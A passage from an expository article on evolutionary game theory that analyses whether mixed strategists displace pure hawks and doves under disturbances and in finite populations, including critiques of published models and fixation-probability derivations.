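The equivalence can also fail when contests take time. Varga and Garay (2024), in *Dynamically Unstable ESS in Matrix Games Under Time Constraints*, studied animals that must wait after a contest, perhaps to recover from an injury or handle food. Fitness is then payoff per unit of time, and because this is a ratio, it is no longer linear in an animal's own probabilities. They found games with three actions in which a mixed strategy resists any single mutant strategy, but the matching population of pure strategists moves away from equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, arbitrarily small differences in waiting times can cause this instability, and the frequencies can end up in a stable cycle.

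*The ESS and replicator equation in matrix games under time constraints* explains that if contests take time, the pure strategists are at equilibrium when the average strategy of the active animals, those not waiting, equals the ESS. If hawks spend longer recovering than doves, the proportion of hawks in the whole population will therefore be higher than the ESS probability of playing hawk.

### Contests between two populations

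So far, animals have played against members of their own population. Suppose instead that two species compete for nest holes, and that each contest is between one animal from each species. Let x be the share of hawks in the first population and z the share in the second. With the usual Hawk-Dove payoffs,

x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2z)

z′ = z(1 − z)(1 − 2x).

Both populations are at rest when half their members are hawks, but they do not return there after a disturbance. If the first has 51 per cent hawks and the second 49 per cent, hawks in the first earn 0.53 and doves 0.51, so hawks become more common. In the second, hawks earn 0.47 and doves 0.49, so hawks become rarer. At first, the difference between the two shares of hawks doubles about every 1.4 units of time. In the end, the first population is all hawks, which earn 2, and the second is all doves, which earn 0.

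The hawks' abundance no longer limits their success, because they never meet one another. *Coevolutionary Instability of Mixed Nash Solutions* (Eshel and Akin, 1983) addressed the general problem. Selection restores both populations only to strict equilibria, in which each population uses one action and would do worse with any other. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain the result by imagining a small cloud of starting points. After a suitable change in the speed of motion, the cloud keeps its volume as the populations evolve. It may stretch or rotate, but it can't shrink to a point, as it would have to if selection restored a mix of all the actions.

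Some mixed equilibria are more stable than the one in the Hawk-Dove game. If one side's gain is the other's loss, the two populations can circle the equilibrium indefinitely. They stay near it if they start near it, but they do not converge on it.

Selten had reached a related conclusion in 1980 for a single population whose members can take either of two roles. Suppose each animal owns the territory in some contests and intrudes in others, and has a separate probability of playing hawk in each role. The residents play hawk half the time in both. A mutant that always plays hawk as an owner, but matches the residents as an intruder, earns the same against them as they do. It also does as well against another mutant as a resident would, because the two differ only when they are owners, and the mutant intruder they then face behaves like a resident intruder. The mutant thus ties on both ESS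 conditions, so the residents' strategy is not an ESS. The argument works for any mixed equilibrium in such a game. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, note that the ESSs of such a game correspond exactly to the strict equilibria of the game between the two roles. In this example, they are to fight as owner and yield as intruder, or the reverse.

Mixed strategists can slow the collapse of the equilibrium between two species, but they can't prevent it. If 90 per cent of each population plays hawk half the time and the rest are pure hawks and doves in equal numbers, the difference between the populations takes about 14 units of time to double instead of 1.4. If everyone in both populations mixes, nothing changes until mutants arrive. If a few hawks then appear in one population, they earn the same as everyone else as long as the other population still plays hawk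 half the time, so selection doesn't remove them, although it would in the ordinary Hawk-Dove game.

Contests within each population can restore stability. Suppose the two species are alike and play the same Hawk-Dove game in every contest. If more than half of an animal's contests are against its own species, an excess of hawks hurts hawks more than it helps them, and both populations return to playing Hawk half the time. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) compares several extensions of the ESS to two populations to find which matches this kind of stability. At the restored equilibrium, pure and mixed strategists again earn the same payoff, so selection does not determine their proportions.

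## How does random disturbance favour the mixed strategy?

On the line of equilibria, every type earns the same payoff, so selection does not change the share of mixed strategists. Few populations stay exactly on the line, because hard winters, epidemics and chance change the numbers of each type. The types then earn different payoffs until average play returns to p*. We assume for now that the payoffs stay fixed and disturbances change only the frequencies of the types.

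### The advantage away from equilibrium

Let δ be the distance between average play, x, and the equilibrium mix, p*. All animals face the same opponents on average, so a mixed strategist can earn more or less than the population average only by playing hawk more or less often than the average animal does. Its lead is the difference in how often it plays hawk, times the amount by which hawk is the better action:

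f_M − φ = (p* − x)(f_H − f_D).

In the Hawk-Dove game, f_H − f_D is (C/2)(p* − x). Therefore

f_M − φ = kδ², where k = C/2.

With C = 4, k is 2. The mixed strategist earns more than the average whether average play is too high or too low, because δ² is positive in both cases.

Suppose 60 per cent of a population of pure strategists are hawks. Hawks earn 0.2 and doves 0.4, so the average is 0.6 · 0.2 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.28. A mixed strategist earns 0.3, which is 0.02, or 2 · 0.1², above the average. If only 40 per cent are hawks, all the payoffs are higher, but the mixed strategist earns 0.7, which is again 0.02 above the average of 0.68.

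In either case, the pure type that has become rarer does better than the mixed strategist. But the action that has become too common is always the worse one, so the average animal uses it more often than a mixed strategist does. At 60 per cent hawks, the average animal plays hawk, the worse action, in 60 per cent of its contests, and the mixed strategist does so in 50 per cent.

Every ESS earns more than the population average after a small disturbance, as Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund proved in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1979). In Zeeman's game, where the equilibrium mix is not an ESS, some disturbances leave the mixed strategist earning less than the average. In the game of drivers choosing left or right, k is negative and every disturbance leaves the mixed strategist below the average.

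Biologists first noticed this kind of advantage in sex ratios. If 60 per cent of the young in a mating group are male, a son is worth 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 and a daughter 1/0.4 = 2.5. The average value per offspring is 2 whatever the sex ratio, but for a mother with equal numbers of sons and daughters it is 2.08. The same is true if 60 per cent are female. Verner argued in 1965 that mothers with balanced broods would gain from such local fluctuations. Taylor and Sauer (1980), in *The Selective Advantage of Sex-Ratio Homeostasis*, calculated the gain for a gene that makes its carriers produce equal numbers of sons and daughters when other mothers' broods vary by chance. If the gene is dominant and has frequency p, its advantage is (1 − p)²/2G, where G is the number of young born in the group.

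The advantage is largest when the gene is rare, because as it spreads, balanced broods reduce the fluctuations they benefit from. It is smaller in large groups, where chance imbalances are smaller. In simulations with about 20 animals, a dominant gene that began at a frequency of one half took over in 56.2 per cent of 968 runs, compared with the 50 per cent expected for a neutral gene.

### From a temporary lead to a lasting gain

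When hawks are too common, doves gain more than mixed strategists do, but the doves' gain reverses the next time doves are too common. Mixed strategists gain in both cases. How much of the gain lasts depends on the ratio hd/m². Selection never changes this ratio, so its value just after a disturbance determines where on the line the population settles.

If a disturbance changes a population from 30 per cent hawks, 30 per cent doves and 40 per cent mixed strategists to 50, 10 and 40 per cent, the ratio hd/m² falls from 0.5625 to 0.3125. Selection then reduces the hawks and increases the doves until their shares are equal, without changing the ratio. The population comes to rest at the only point on the line with a ratio of 0.3125, which has 26.4 per cent hawks, 26.4 per cent doves and 47.2 per cent mixed strategists. It would have come to rest at the same point if doves had risen to 50 per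 cent and hawks had fallen to 10.

Disturbance acts like a ratchet that increases the share of mixed strategists. For a fixed combined share of hawks and doves, the product hd is largest when the two are equally common. Any disturbance that swaps one for the other therefore lowers hd/m², and a lower ratio on the line means more mixed strategists. Nunn and colleagues derive a corresponding constant for any three types. For pure hawks, pure doves and equilibrium mixers, it is h^p* d^(1−p*)/m, which equals the square root of hd/m² when p* is one half.

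The gain from one disturbance follows exactly. Let s be the imbalance between the pure types as a fraction of their total, s = |h − d|/(h + d). By the time the population is back on the line, the odds m/(1 − m), which compare the number of mixed strategists with the number of pure ones, have grown by a factor of

1/√(1 − s²).

In the example, s is 2/3 and the odds rise from 0.667 to 0.894. Smaller imbalances have much smaller effects. The last column of the table gives the number of disturbances needed to raise mixed strategists from 1 to 50 per cent of the population, assuming that each disturbance only swaps hawks and doves and that the population returns to the line before the next one.

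| Pure types after each disturbance | Factor by which the odds grow | Disturbances needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51 : 49 | 1.0002 | about 23,000 |
| 55 : 45 | 1.005 | about 910 |
| 60 : 40 | 1.021 | about 225 |
| 75 : 25 | 1.155 | about 32 |

The payoffs do not appear in the formula. Doubling V and C doubles the mixed strategists' lead but also makes average play return to p* twice as fast, so the lead lasts half as long. Nunn and colleagues point out that the paths back to the line depend only on V/C.

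A single disturbance changes the shares only once. *Evolutionary games* (2018) shows that in the Hawk-Dove game, without further noise, every strategy present at the start remains in the population indefinitely. Mixed strategists can displace the others only if disturbances keep occurring. The population also returns to the line more slowly as mixed strategists become common, so late in the process a second disturbance may arrive before the population has recovered from the first.

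Other populations with a line of equilibria can drift along it for a similar reason. Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, modelled microbes that release a substance that benefits all their neighbours, such as an enzyme made by yeast. If making the substance does not reduce a microbe's rate of reproduction, producers and non-producers can coexist in any proportion, but producers sustain a larger total population. Random births and deaths push the population to either side of the line equally often. The paths back are slanted, so on average the population returns with more producers than before. In the Hawk-Dove game, the paths on both sides of the line curve towards the mixed strategists.

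### Martins and Vicente's claim

Martins and Vicente used this advantage to argue that pure and mixed strategists are not equivalent after all. They took as their example the snowdrift game, because experiments had suggested that it might explain cooperation between unrelated people better than the more familiar Prisoner's Dilemma. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each can cooperate by shovelling or defect by waiting. If anyone shovels, both drivers get a benefit b. The work costs c, which two cooperators share and a lone cooperator bears in full. With b = 4 and c = 2, the payoffs to the driver on the left are:

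| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | 4 | 0 |

As in the Hawk-Dove game, the better action is the opposite of the other player's. If others cooperate with probability x, cooperating earns 2 + x and defecting earns 4x, so the equilibrium mix is p* = 2/3. (The paper's general formula for p* gives 1/3 for these payoffs, but its formula for the snowdrift game is correct.) Cooperating earns 3(p* − x) more than defecting, so k is 3. At 60 per cent cooperation, the population average is 2.52 and a mixed strategist earns 2.533.

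They claimed that mixed strategists can invade a population of pure strategists in any two-player game where both actions coexist at equilibrium, given an "arbitrarily small amount of noise". They supported this with an equation, a simulation and a verbal argument. The simulation began with pure cooperators and defectors at equilibrium and one mixed strategist who cooperated with probability 2/3. The mixed strategists drove both pure types to extinction. One successful run shows that a lone mixed strategist can take over, but not how often it does.

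### What the equation shows

For the equation, let y be the share of pure cooperators, and suppose that the share of pure defectors exceeds its value on the line by a small amount ε. Cooperating is then the better action, and with these payoffs Martins and Vicente's formula gives

dy/dt ≈ (4/3) ε y.

They then replaced ε with continual random noise of strength σ and obtained

d log y = α dW − ½α² dt,

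where α = 4σ/3 and dW is a random step with a mean of zero. The second term makes log y decline steadily. They concluded that y tends to zero, and that the population comes to consist only of mixed strategists.

Pure cooperators do no worse on average, even though log y declines. If a quantity grows or shrinks by half with equal probability, its expected value stays constant, but one increase and one decrease together leave it at 1.5 · 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting value. The snowdrift equation describes the continuous version of this process, geometric Brownian motion. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, explain that with a mean growth rate μ and noise of strength σ, the typical path grows only at the rate μ − σ²/2. In their example, the mean grows by 5 per cent per unit of time while the typical path shrinks by 5 per cent. Here μ is zero, so the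 mean of y stays constant while typical paths fall.

The mean of y cannot stay constant in a population that begins with almost no mixed strategists. Such a population starts at y = 2/3, the highest value possible on the line. If most paths fall from there, the mean can stay constant only if others rise above 2/3. When α²t reaches 1, the median of y is about 0.40, and the formula gives a 31 per cent probability of values above 2/3. The approximation therefore can't describe the whole course of an invasion.

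Even the typical decline depends on how the noise entered the equation. In the undisturbed dynamics, ε dies away at a rate proportional to y as the population returns to the line. When y is smaller, it responds more slowly but for longer, and these effects cancel, so the total change in y is p*ε whatever the value of y. Martins and Vicente replaced ε with noise that does not die away, which kept the slower response but removed its longer duration. The random steps in y are therefore proportional to y, and this produces the term −½α².

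The equation also omits the mixed strategists' advantage of kδ², because it keeps only terms proportional to ε and this advantage depends on the square of the disturbance.

Martins and Vicente reasoned that when the ratio of the pure types changes, mixed strategists earn more than the average until the ratio is restored, whichever type was in excess. Repeated disturbances should therefore increase the mixed strategists' share until the pure types disappear. This reasoning correctly describes selection after each disturbance, but whether mixed strategists take over also depends on how the disturbances directly change their share.

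### Which disturbances favour mixed strategists?

The argument works best for disturbances that only swap one pure type for the other. Each such disturbance raises the share of mixed strategists, and if the disturbances continue and don't keep getting weaker, that share approaches 100 per cent.

If disturbances also change the mixed strategists' own share at random, a population can lose its mixed strategists by chance. Selection makes their expected share rise as long as these direct changes average zero, but this does not protect every population. Weaker noise slows the whole process without reducing the risk. After n disturbances of typical size s, the random changes amount to about s√n, while the gain from selection is proportional to s²n. Both become large after roughly the same number of disturbances, 1/s².

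Martins and Vicente had in mind a different kind of noise, environmental changes that affect the replication of whole types. An epidemic that kills a third of all hawks changes the shares as much in a population of a million as in one of a thousand, whereas the noise from individual births and deaths weakens as the population grows. Such shocks do not necessarily favour mixed strategists, because they multiply a type's numbers instead of adding to or subtracting from its share.

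Suppose a population of 30 per cent hawks, 30 per cent doves and 40 per cent mixed strategists loses a third of its hawks. Mixed strategists now make up 44.4 per cent of the survivors, and selection raises their share to 44.9 per cent as the population returns to the line. Later, a good season increases the number of hawks by half. This reduces the mixed strategists' share to 39.5 per cent, and selection then raises it to exactly 40. Selection favoured mixed strategists after both shocks, but their share ended where it began because the first shock multiplied hd/m² by 2/3 and the second by 3/2.

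Imhof (2005), in *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics*, studied a model of this kind, which Fudenberg and Harris had introduced in 1992. Each type's numbers grow at a rate equal to its payoff plus a random shock of its own, which affects all its carriers at once. Applying Imhof's equations to hawks, doves and mixed strategists gives

d log(hd/m²) = [σ_M² − (σ_H² + σ_D²)/2] dt + random terms with a mean of zero,

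where σ_H, σ_D and σ_M are the strengths of the shocks to the three types. The payoffs cancel because a mixed strategist earns the average of what hawks and doves earn. If all three types are equally noisy, the bracket is zero and the ratio has no trend in either direction. With small shocks, the population is then about as likely, after a very long time, to have almost no mixed strategists as to have almost nothing else.

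Mixed strategists still gain a lead of kδ² from the fluctuations of the other types in this model, but their own fluctuations cancel it. When a few mixed strategists live among pure hawks and doves, and every type has shocks of strength 0.2, Imhof's bound on how far noise keeps a population from its ESS implies that the mixed strategists' lead averages at most 0.01 in the long run. For shocks this small, it is close to that value. But Peters and Klein's formula implies that the shocks reduce the typical growth rate of the mixed strategists by 0.2²/2 = 0.02. They reduce that of the hawks and doves taken together by only 0.01, because the shocks to two separate types partly offset each other. The mixed strategists therefore lose 0.01 more than the hawks and doves do, which offsets their lead.

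This model is the most literal version of the noise that Martins and Vicente describe, and it contradicts their claim that any noise is enough. Mixed strategists have a systematic advantage only if their growth is steadier than that of the pure types, so that σ_M² is less than the average of σ_H² and σ_D². That could happen if the environment affected behaviours instead of types, because mixed strategists would divide their exposure between the two behaviours. However, the payoffs would then no longer be fixed.

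### Perturbations and diversity

*Mutations, perturbations and evolutionarily stable strategies* (Hines, 1982) examined how small disturbances affect the diversity of strategies in a population, a quarter of a century before Martins and Vicente. Diversity means the variance and covariance of the animals' probabilities, so it falls as mixed strategists replace pure ones along the line of equilibria in the Hawk-Dove game. Hines found that slight perturbations of the payoffs reduce diversity, but slight mutations in the frequencies of strategies increase it. He suggested that the two effects together might be related to the amount of diversity in a stable population.

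The first finding resembles the ratchet because a change in payoffs also separates average play from the equilibrium mix, though it does so by moving the equilibrium. The finding is not direct evidence about disturbances of frequencies. The only such disturbances Hines considered were mutations, which added to diversity.

Hines later qualified the result in a letter, *Comment on 'Mutations, perturbations and evolutionarily stable strategies'* (1995). His original calculation had omitted a term that depends on the skewness of the strategies, which is how lopsided their distribution is around the average. The term is zero for a symmetric distribution, and Hines had expected it to be small whenever the strategies were close together. The letter shows that it can outweigh all the other terms as the strategies become concentrated around the ESS, and that it can either raise or lower diversity.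 The 1982 analysis therefore identified conditions under which diversity would fall, but did not show that a fall was likely.

Skewness also affects the ratchet. When the population in the earlier example moves from 30 per cent of each pure type to 50 per cent hawks and 10 per cent doves, the variance drops from 0.15 to 0.11. As selection restores the balance, the variance rises to 0.132, even though mixed strategists become more common throughout the return. The population still ends less diverse than it started, because selection replaces only part of the diversity that the disturbance removed.

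## How often does the mixed strategy win in a finite population?

Births and deaths are partly random, so average play in a finite population keeps moving away from the equilibrium mix. When it does, mixed strategists earn more than the average until selection brings play back to equilibrium. One might therefore expect mixed strategists to take over eventually. This is called the trembling hand hypothesis, after the game theorists' term for a player who occasionally chooses an action by mistake. Maynard Smith argued in 1988 that a finite population playing the Hawk-Dove game is more likely to evolve a mixed ESS than a genetic polymorphism. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that mixed strategists almost surely take over a large population, because selection usually overcomes chance when numbers are large.

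Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith studied the question with increasingly complex models, from simple fluctuating selection to a finite Hawk-Dove population. They concluded that the ESS framework has important limitations for studying how complex behaviour evolves. Nunn and colleagues describe later simulation studies of the hypothesis as contradictory in some situations. Their own analysis and a short calculation show that mixed strategists have an advantage but are not certain to succeed.

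### Winning by luck alone

Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, review two standard models of a population of constant size N. In the Wright–Fisher process, all the animals reproduce at once, each contributing young to a large pool in proportion to its fitness, and a random sample of N young forms the next generation. In the Moran process, one animal at a time produces a single offspring, which replaces an animal chosen at random. Fitter animals are more likely to become parents, but less fit animals sometimes reproduce by chance. Neither process creates new types, so a type that dies out never returns.

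A type's fixation probability is its chance of eventually taking over the whole population. If every type has the same fitness, a type's share is as likely to rise as to fall by the same amount, so its expected value never changes. The share must end at 0 or 1, so the chance that it ends at 1 equals its starting value. A neutral type that begins with a third of the population takes over one time in three, and a single neutral mutant in a population of N does so with probability 1/N.

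Even a small advantage can make a large difference if it stays the same as the population grows. Suppose that a type grows faster than its rivals by a fraction a per generation. In the Wright–Fisher process, its fixation probability from a starting share m is approximately

(1 − e^(−2Nam)) / (1 − e^(−2Na)).

With a constant advantage of 0.1 per cent and a starting share of one third, the mixed strategy has a 36 per cent chance of winning in a population of 100 and a 99.9 per cent chance in a population of 10,000. The strong form of the trembling hand hypothesis would be correct if mixed strategists had a constant advantage like this. But their advantage is kδ², where δ is the distance of average play from p*, and it shrinks as the population grows because average play stays closer to p*.

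### How far sampling moves average play

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, derived equations for the Moran process with any number of types. The equations combine selection with random changes whose variance is proportional to 1/N. The same scaling holds in the Wright–Fisher process because the N young that survive are a sample of the pool. Their average play differs from the pool's by a sampling error with variance Var(q)/N, where Var(q) is the variance among individuals in the probability of playing hawk. Among 1,000 animals, half of them pure hawks and half pure doves, the typical error is 1.6 percentage points per generation.

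Errors from successive generations would add up if selection did not correct them. To compare these errors with selection, let β be the strength of selection, meaning the extra fraction by which a type grows per generation when it has a payoff lead of 1. We assume β is small enough that selection is gradual, but large enough that selection acts before chance changes the types' shares.

Selection then removes a fraction βk Var(q) of the gap δ in each generation, and about twice that fraction of δ². Sampling adds Var(q)/N to δ² on average. The gains and losses balance when

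2βk Var(q) · δ² = Var(q)/N,

which gives an average δ² of 1/(2βkN). The mixed strategists' lead over the population average, measured in growth per generation, is βkδ². On average it is therefore

βk · 1/(2βkN) = 1/(2N).

The payoffs cancel out of the mixed strategists' average lead. In a population of 1,000 with V = 2, C = 4 and β = 0.1, average play is typically 5 percentage points away from one half, and the lead averages 0.0005. If β is 0.05 instead, selection corrects errors half as fast, so average play is typically about 7 points away. The average lead is still 0.0005, because an error of a given size now puts the other animals at a smaller disadvantage.

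Var(q) also cancels, because mixed strategists reduce sampling errors in average play but slow the correction of those errors to the same extent. A mixed strategist's lead over the average is therefore 1/(2N) whether mixed strategists are rare or common.

This calculation takes its payoffs from the replicator equation, in which an animal's opponents are a random sample of the whole population, itself included.

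### From the lead to a fixation probability

A lead of 1/(2N) raises the mixed strategists' share m by an average of m/(2N) per generation. Sampling also changes m directly, with a variance of m(1 − m)/N, and these changes are typically much larger in any one generation. If 400 of 1,000 animals are mixed strategists, the lead adds an average of one fifth of an animal per generation, while sampling typically adds or removes about 15.

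To find out which effect decides the outcome, let n be the number of pure strategists, and imagine that n changes by one animal at a time. Producing one generation's variance takes Nm(1 − m) such steps. Over that generation, the pure strategists lose m/2 animals on average, which comes to 1/(2n) of an animal per step. So each step

- lowers n by one with probability 1/2 + 1/(4n),
- raises n by one with probability 1/2 − 1/(4n).

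With these probabilities, the average of n² never changes. If both directions were equally likely, a step would increase n² by 1 on average, because (n + 1)² and (n − 1)² have an average of n² + 1. The bias towards lower n reduces the average by 4n · 1/(4n) = 1, which cancels this increase.

The process ends when n is 0 or N, and n² is then 0 or N². For the average to stay the same, the pure strategists must win with probability n²/N², or (1 − m)². The fixation probability of the mixed strategists is therefore

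1 − (1 − m)².

If a third of the population start as mixed strategists, they take over with probability 5/9, compared with 1/3 for a neutral type. If half do, the probability is 3/4. A single mixed strategist in a population of N, with the rest hawks and doves, takes over with probability 2/N − 1/N², almost exactly twice that of a neutral mutant. In a population of 1,000, a lone mixed strategist therefore fails about 998 times in 1,000. The single successful run that Martins and Vicente published would be a rare event if births and deaths were the only source of noise.

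The mixed strategists' advantage matters more when pure strategists are rare. Pure strategists who make up 10 per cent of the population have a 1 per cent chance of displacing the mixed strategists, compared with 10 per cent for a neutral type with the same share. Mixed strategists always lead the population average by 1/(2N), but when they are common they make up most of that average. Their lead over the pure strategists alone is 1/(2n), where n is the number of pure strategists, so it rises from 0.0005 when 1,000 remain to 0.005 when 100 remain.

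### Why a larger population does not help

Population size enters the formula only through the share that one mutant represents. A tenfold increase in N cuts both the mixed strategists' lead and the variance of the random changes in their share to a tenth. The population therefore takes about ten times as long to reach an outcome, but the probability of each outcome stays the same. In the step-by-step version, the bias depends only on how many pure strategists remain. With 500 left, the next step favours the mixed strategists with probability 0.5005, whether the population has a thousand animals or a million.

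Population size matters below a certain point. If N is so small, or β so weak, that selection has hardly any effect before chance eliminates a type, all the types are practically neutral, and mixed strategists who start with a one-third share win about a third of the time. In populations large enough for selection to keep average play near p*, their chance of winning is close to 5/9, and increasing N further does not raise it towards 1.

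The fixation probability depends little on the details of reproduction. If N births count as one generation, random changes have twice as much variance in the Moran process as in the Wright–Fisher process. Average play then strays further from equilibrium, so the mixed strategists' lead also doubles and the fixation probability stays the same. The equilibrium doesn't have to be one half either, because the balance between sampling and selection gives a lead of 1/(2N) for any p*.

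The calculation breaks down when the pure strategists are nearly gone, because the population then returns to the line of equilibria too slowly. With C = 4 and β = 0.1, selection takes about 20/(1 − m) generations to reduce an imbalance, while random drift can remove the remaining pure strategists in roughly N(1 − m) generations. In a population of 10,000, these times are equal when about 450 pure strategists are left. By then, their chance of winning under the formula is only 0.2 per cent, so an error from that point on has almost no effect on the final result.

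### Random kicks and curved paths

The same drift towards mixed strategists can be derived from the shape of the paths the population takes back to the line. Parsons and Rogers (2015), in *Dimension reduction for stochastic dynamical systems forced onto a manifold*, give a general method for systems of this kind, in which a strong force holds the state near a line or surface of resting points while weak noise keeps knocking it off. For each state, they work out where the system would come to rest if the noise stopped, and then follow that resting point instead of the state. Katzenberger proved in 1991 that, as the noise becomes weak, the motion of the full system approaches that of a simpler one confined to the line.

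Restricting the original equations to the line is not enough, because equal kicks to either side need not cancel. The system may return to a different point on the line from where it started. Parsons and Rogers identify three possible causes: the return paths may meet the line at an angle that varies along it, the line may be curved, or the paths may be curved.

In the Hawk-Dove game with p* = 1/2, only the curvature of the paths matters. The line of equilibria is straight, and all the paths cross it in the same direction, swapping hawks for doves. But hd/m² is constant along each path, so the path bends towards the mixed strategists as it approaches the line from either side.

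To see how much this adds, suppose that a kick creates a small imbalance u between the shares of hawks and doves without changing m. Following the path back to the line gives a final share of mixed strategists of about

m + m u² / (2(1 − m)).

One generation of sampling produces an imbalance with an average square of (1 − m)/N. Substituting this for u² gives an average gain of m/(2N), the same as before. With 1,000 animals and m = 0.4, the average of u² is 0.0006 and the average gain is 0.0002. The calculation uses the payoffs only through the shape of the paths, which is another way to see why they do not affect the result.

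### The analysis by Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers

Nunn and colleagues applied this method in 2026 to explain the conflicting simulations. They added noise from births and deaths to the replicator equation for three types, with the noise's variance inversely proportional to the population size, K. They then reduced the equations to motion along the line of equilibria and derived the probability of reaching each end, where the population is either all mixed strategists or only hawks and doves.

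To check the reduction, they simulated the full equations 1,000 times from each of a range of starting proportions, with K = 2,000, V = 1/2 and C = 1. Mixed strategists did better than neutral types but were not certain to win, and a small group of pure strategists almost never displaced them. The curve of the pure strategists' chance of success against their starting proportion is flat at first, so the first few pure strategists barely raise that chance.

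However, their printed formula does not agree with the one derived above. Fixation probabilities depend on twice the average change in a type's share divided by the variance of that change. Let z be the share of pure hawks, which runs from 0 to 1/2 along the line. The average change in z is −m/(4K) per generation and its variance is m(1 − m)/(4K), so the ratio is −2/(1 − m), or

−1/z.

Nunn and colleagues print 1 − 1/z. The additional 1 favours the pure strategists a little. The table compares the results.

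| Mixed strategists at the start | Neutral type | 1 − (1 − m)² | Nunn and colleagues' printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal | 1/K | 2/K | 1.7/K |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.164 |
| One third | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.505 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.706 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.987 |

The two formulas cannot both be right for the same equations. Two independent arguments, one from the balance between sampling and selection and the other from the geometry of the return paths, give −1/z, so the extra term is probably an algebra mistake. Simulations could show which formula is right, because from a one-third share the two differ by five percentage points, about three times the standard error of 1,000 runs. The disagreement does not affect the main conclusion, since neither formula depends on population size except for a single mutant, and neither gives a chance of winning that approaches one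 as the population grows.

### When no type plays the equilibrium mix

Nunn and colleagues also analyse three types that each play hawk with a probability other than p*. For the types to balance, two must lie on one side of p* and the third on the other. The first type to disappear is always one of the two on the same side. The third survives at this stage because selection would make it more common if it became too rare.

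In the earlier example, p* is 0.5 and the types play hawk with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The 0.9 type makes up between a third and a half of the population everywhere on the line of equilibria. Which of the other two survives with it depends on chance, but drift along the line is biased towards the 0.3 type. Halfway along the line, the population has 25 per cent of the 0.1 type, about 33 per cent of the 0.3 type and about 42 per cent of the 0.9 type. From there, the method of Parsons and Rogers gives the 0.3 type a 58 per cent chance of outlasting the 0.1 type, compared with 50 per cent under unbiased drift. An exact equilibrium mixer, starting halfway along its own line with hawks and doves, would have a 75 per cent chance of outlasting them.

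A type gains from being closer to the equilibrium mix p*, even if it does not play p* exactly. The gain is smaller than for exact play, and in both cases a larger population does not increase it.

Orzack and colleagues had also concluded that the starting composition matters. They used Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a random process many times, to measure how often a finite population evolves to a mixed ESS and how often it remains polymorphic. The ESS evolved much less often than earlier work had reported. Its chance of evolving depended on how many strategies were present at the start and how common each was, as the formulas above suggest. It also depended on population size and the type of competition between the animals, which the formulas omit, so a calculation based on the replicator equation's payoffs leaves out factors that matter in real finite populations.

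### How long the outcome takes, and how long it lasts

In a Wright–Fisher population of size N that starts with a third of each type, chance takes about N generations on average to eliminate either the mixed strategists or the pure ones. Nunn and colleagues likewise find that the time until the first of three types disappears is proportional to the population size. In a population of a million animals that breed once a year, this would take about a million years, and the environment would be unlikely to stay the same for that long.

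Once every animal is a mixed strategist, no hawks or doves can appear without mutation or immigration. If the mixed strategists die out instead, hawks and doves remain, and chance could in principle still eliminate one of them, but selection now opposes any large departure from the even mix. Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time until one type is lost grows exponentially with both population size and selection strength.

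For pure hawks and doves with V = 2 and C = 4, this time grows roughly as e^(βN/2). With 1,000 animals and β = 0.1, it is more than 10²¹ generations, compared with about a thousand to lose the mixed strategists. For practical purposes, a population that has lost its mixed strategists stays polymorphic until new types arrive. A fixation probability below one therefore matters, because noise among hawks and doves cannot bring the mixed strategists back. When they start with a third of the population, they are lost four times in nine, despite having a small advantage at every stage.

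### Shocks that do not shrink with population size

The trembling hand hypothesis holds for some kinds of noise. In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) distinguish demographic noise, which disturbs individuals independently, from environmental noise, which the whole population shares. They study the effects of environmental noise in populations large enough for demographic noise to be negligible.

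The noise in Martins and Vicente's equation is equally strong in populations of any size, so we can infer little about demographic noise from their conclusion that pure strategists disappear.

Now suppose that in every generation a shock turns some hawks into doves or some doves into hawks, with equal probability, without directly changing the number of mixed strategists. Let s be the imbalance that one shock would create between equal numbers of hawks and doves, as a fraction of their total. If a shock turns a ratio of 50:50 into 51:49 or 49:51, then s is 0.02. By the ratchet calculation, each shock raises the ratio of mixed to pure strategists by a fraction of about s²/2, which is 0.0002 in this example. Like the fixed advantage in the earlier example, this gain doesn't depend on population size.

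Sampling continues at the same time. When the shocks are added to its effects, twice the average change in m divided by its variance becomes

1/(1 − m) + Ns².

The first term comes from births and deaths and the second from the shocks. The shocks begin to matter when Ns² is about 1, which for s = 0.02 means a population of about 2,500. The table shows the resulting fixation probabilities.

| Population size | From one third, births and deaths only | From one third, with shocks | One mutant, births and deaths only | One mutant, with shocks |
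|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 0.0023 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.0002 | 0.00053 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | more than 0.999 | 0.00002 | 0.00041 |

With shocks of fixed size, mixed strategists that already make up a third of a large population are almost certain to take over, as the trembling hand hypothesis predicts. Weaker shocks would have the same effect in an even larger population, because a large enough N makes Ns² large, however small s is.

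The condition that the shocks do not affect the mixed strategists is essential. In Imhof's model, separate and equally strong shocks to all three types give none of them a lasting advantage, even in a very large population.

A single mixed strategist is still unlikely to take over the population, even when the shocks only exchange hawks and doves. As the population grows, its chance levels off at about s², or 0.0004, instead of falling towards zero. Most mutants die out within a few generations, too soon for a gain of 0.02 per cent per generation to make much difference. In a large population, about 2,500 mixed strategists would have to arise separately, on average, before the descendants of one took over.

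## When does a finite population favour pure strategists instead?

In the replicator equation, each animal's opponents come from the whole population, including the animal itself. But an animal cannot fight itself, so a hawk has one fewer hawk among its possible opponents than a dove does. This slight difference works against mixed strategists, and it matters most in small populations.

### Nobody fights itself

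Take ten animals: four hawks, four doves and two mixed strategists who play hawk half the time. Average play is one half, so the replicator equation gives every type a payoff of 1/2. The result changes if each animal instead meets the other nine equally often:

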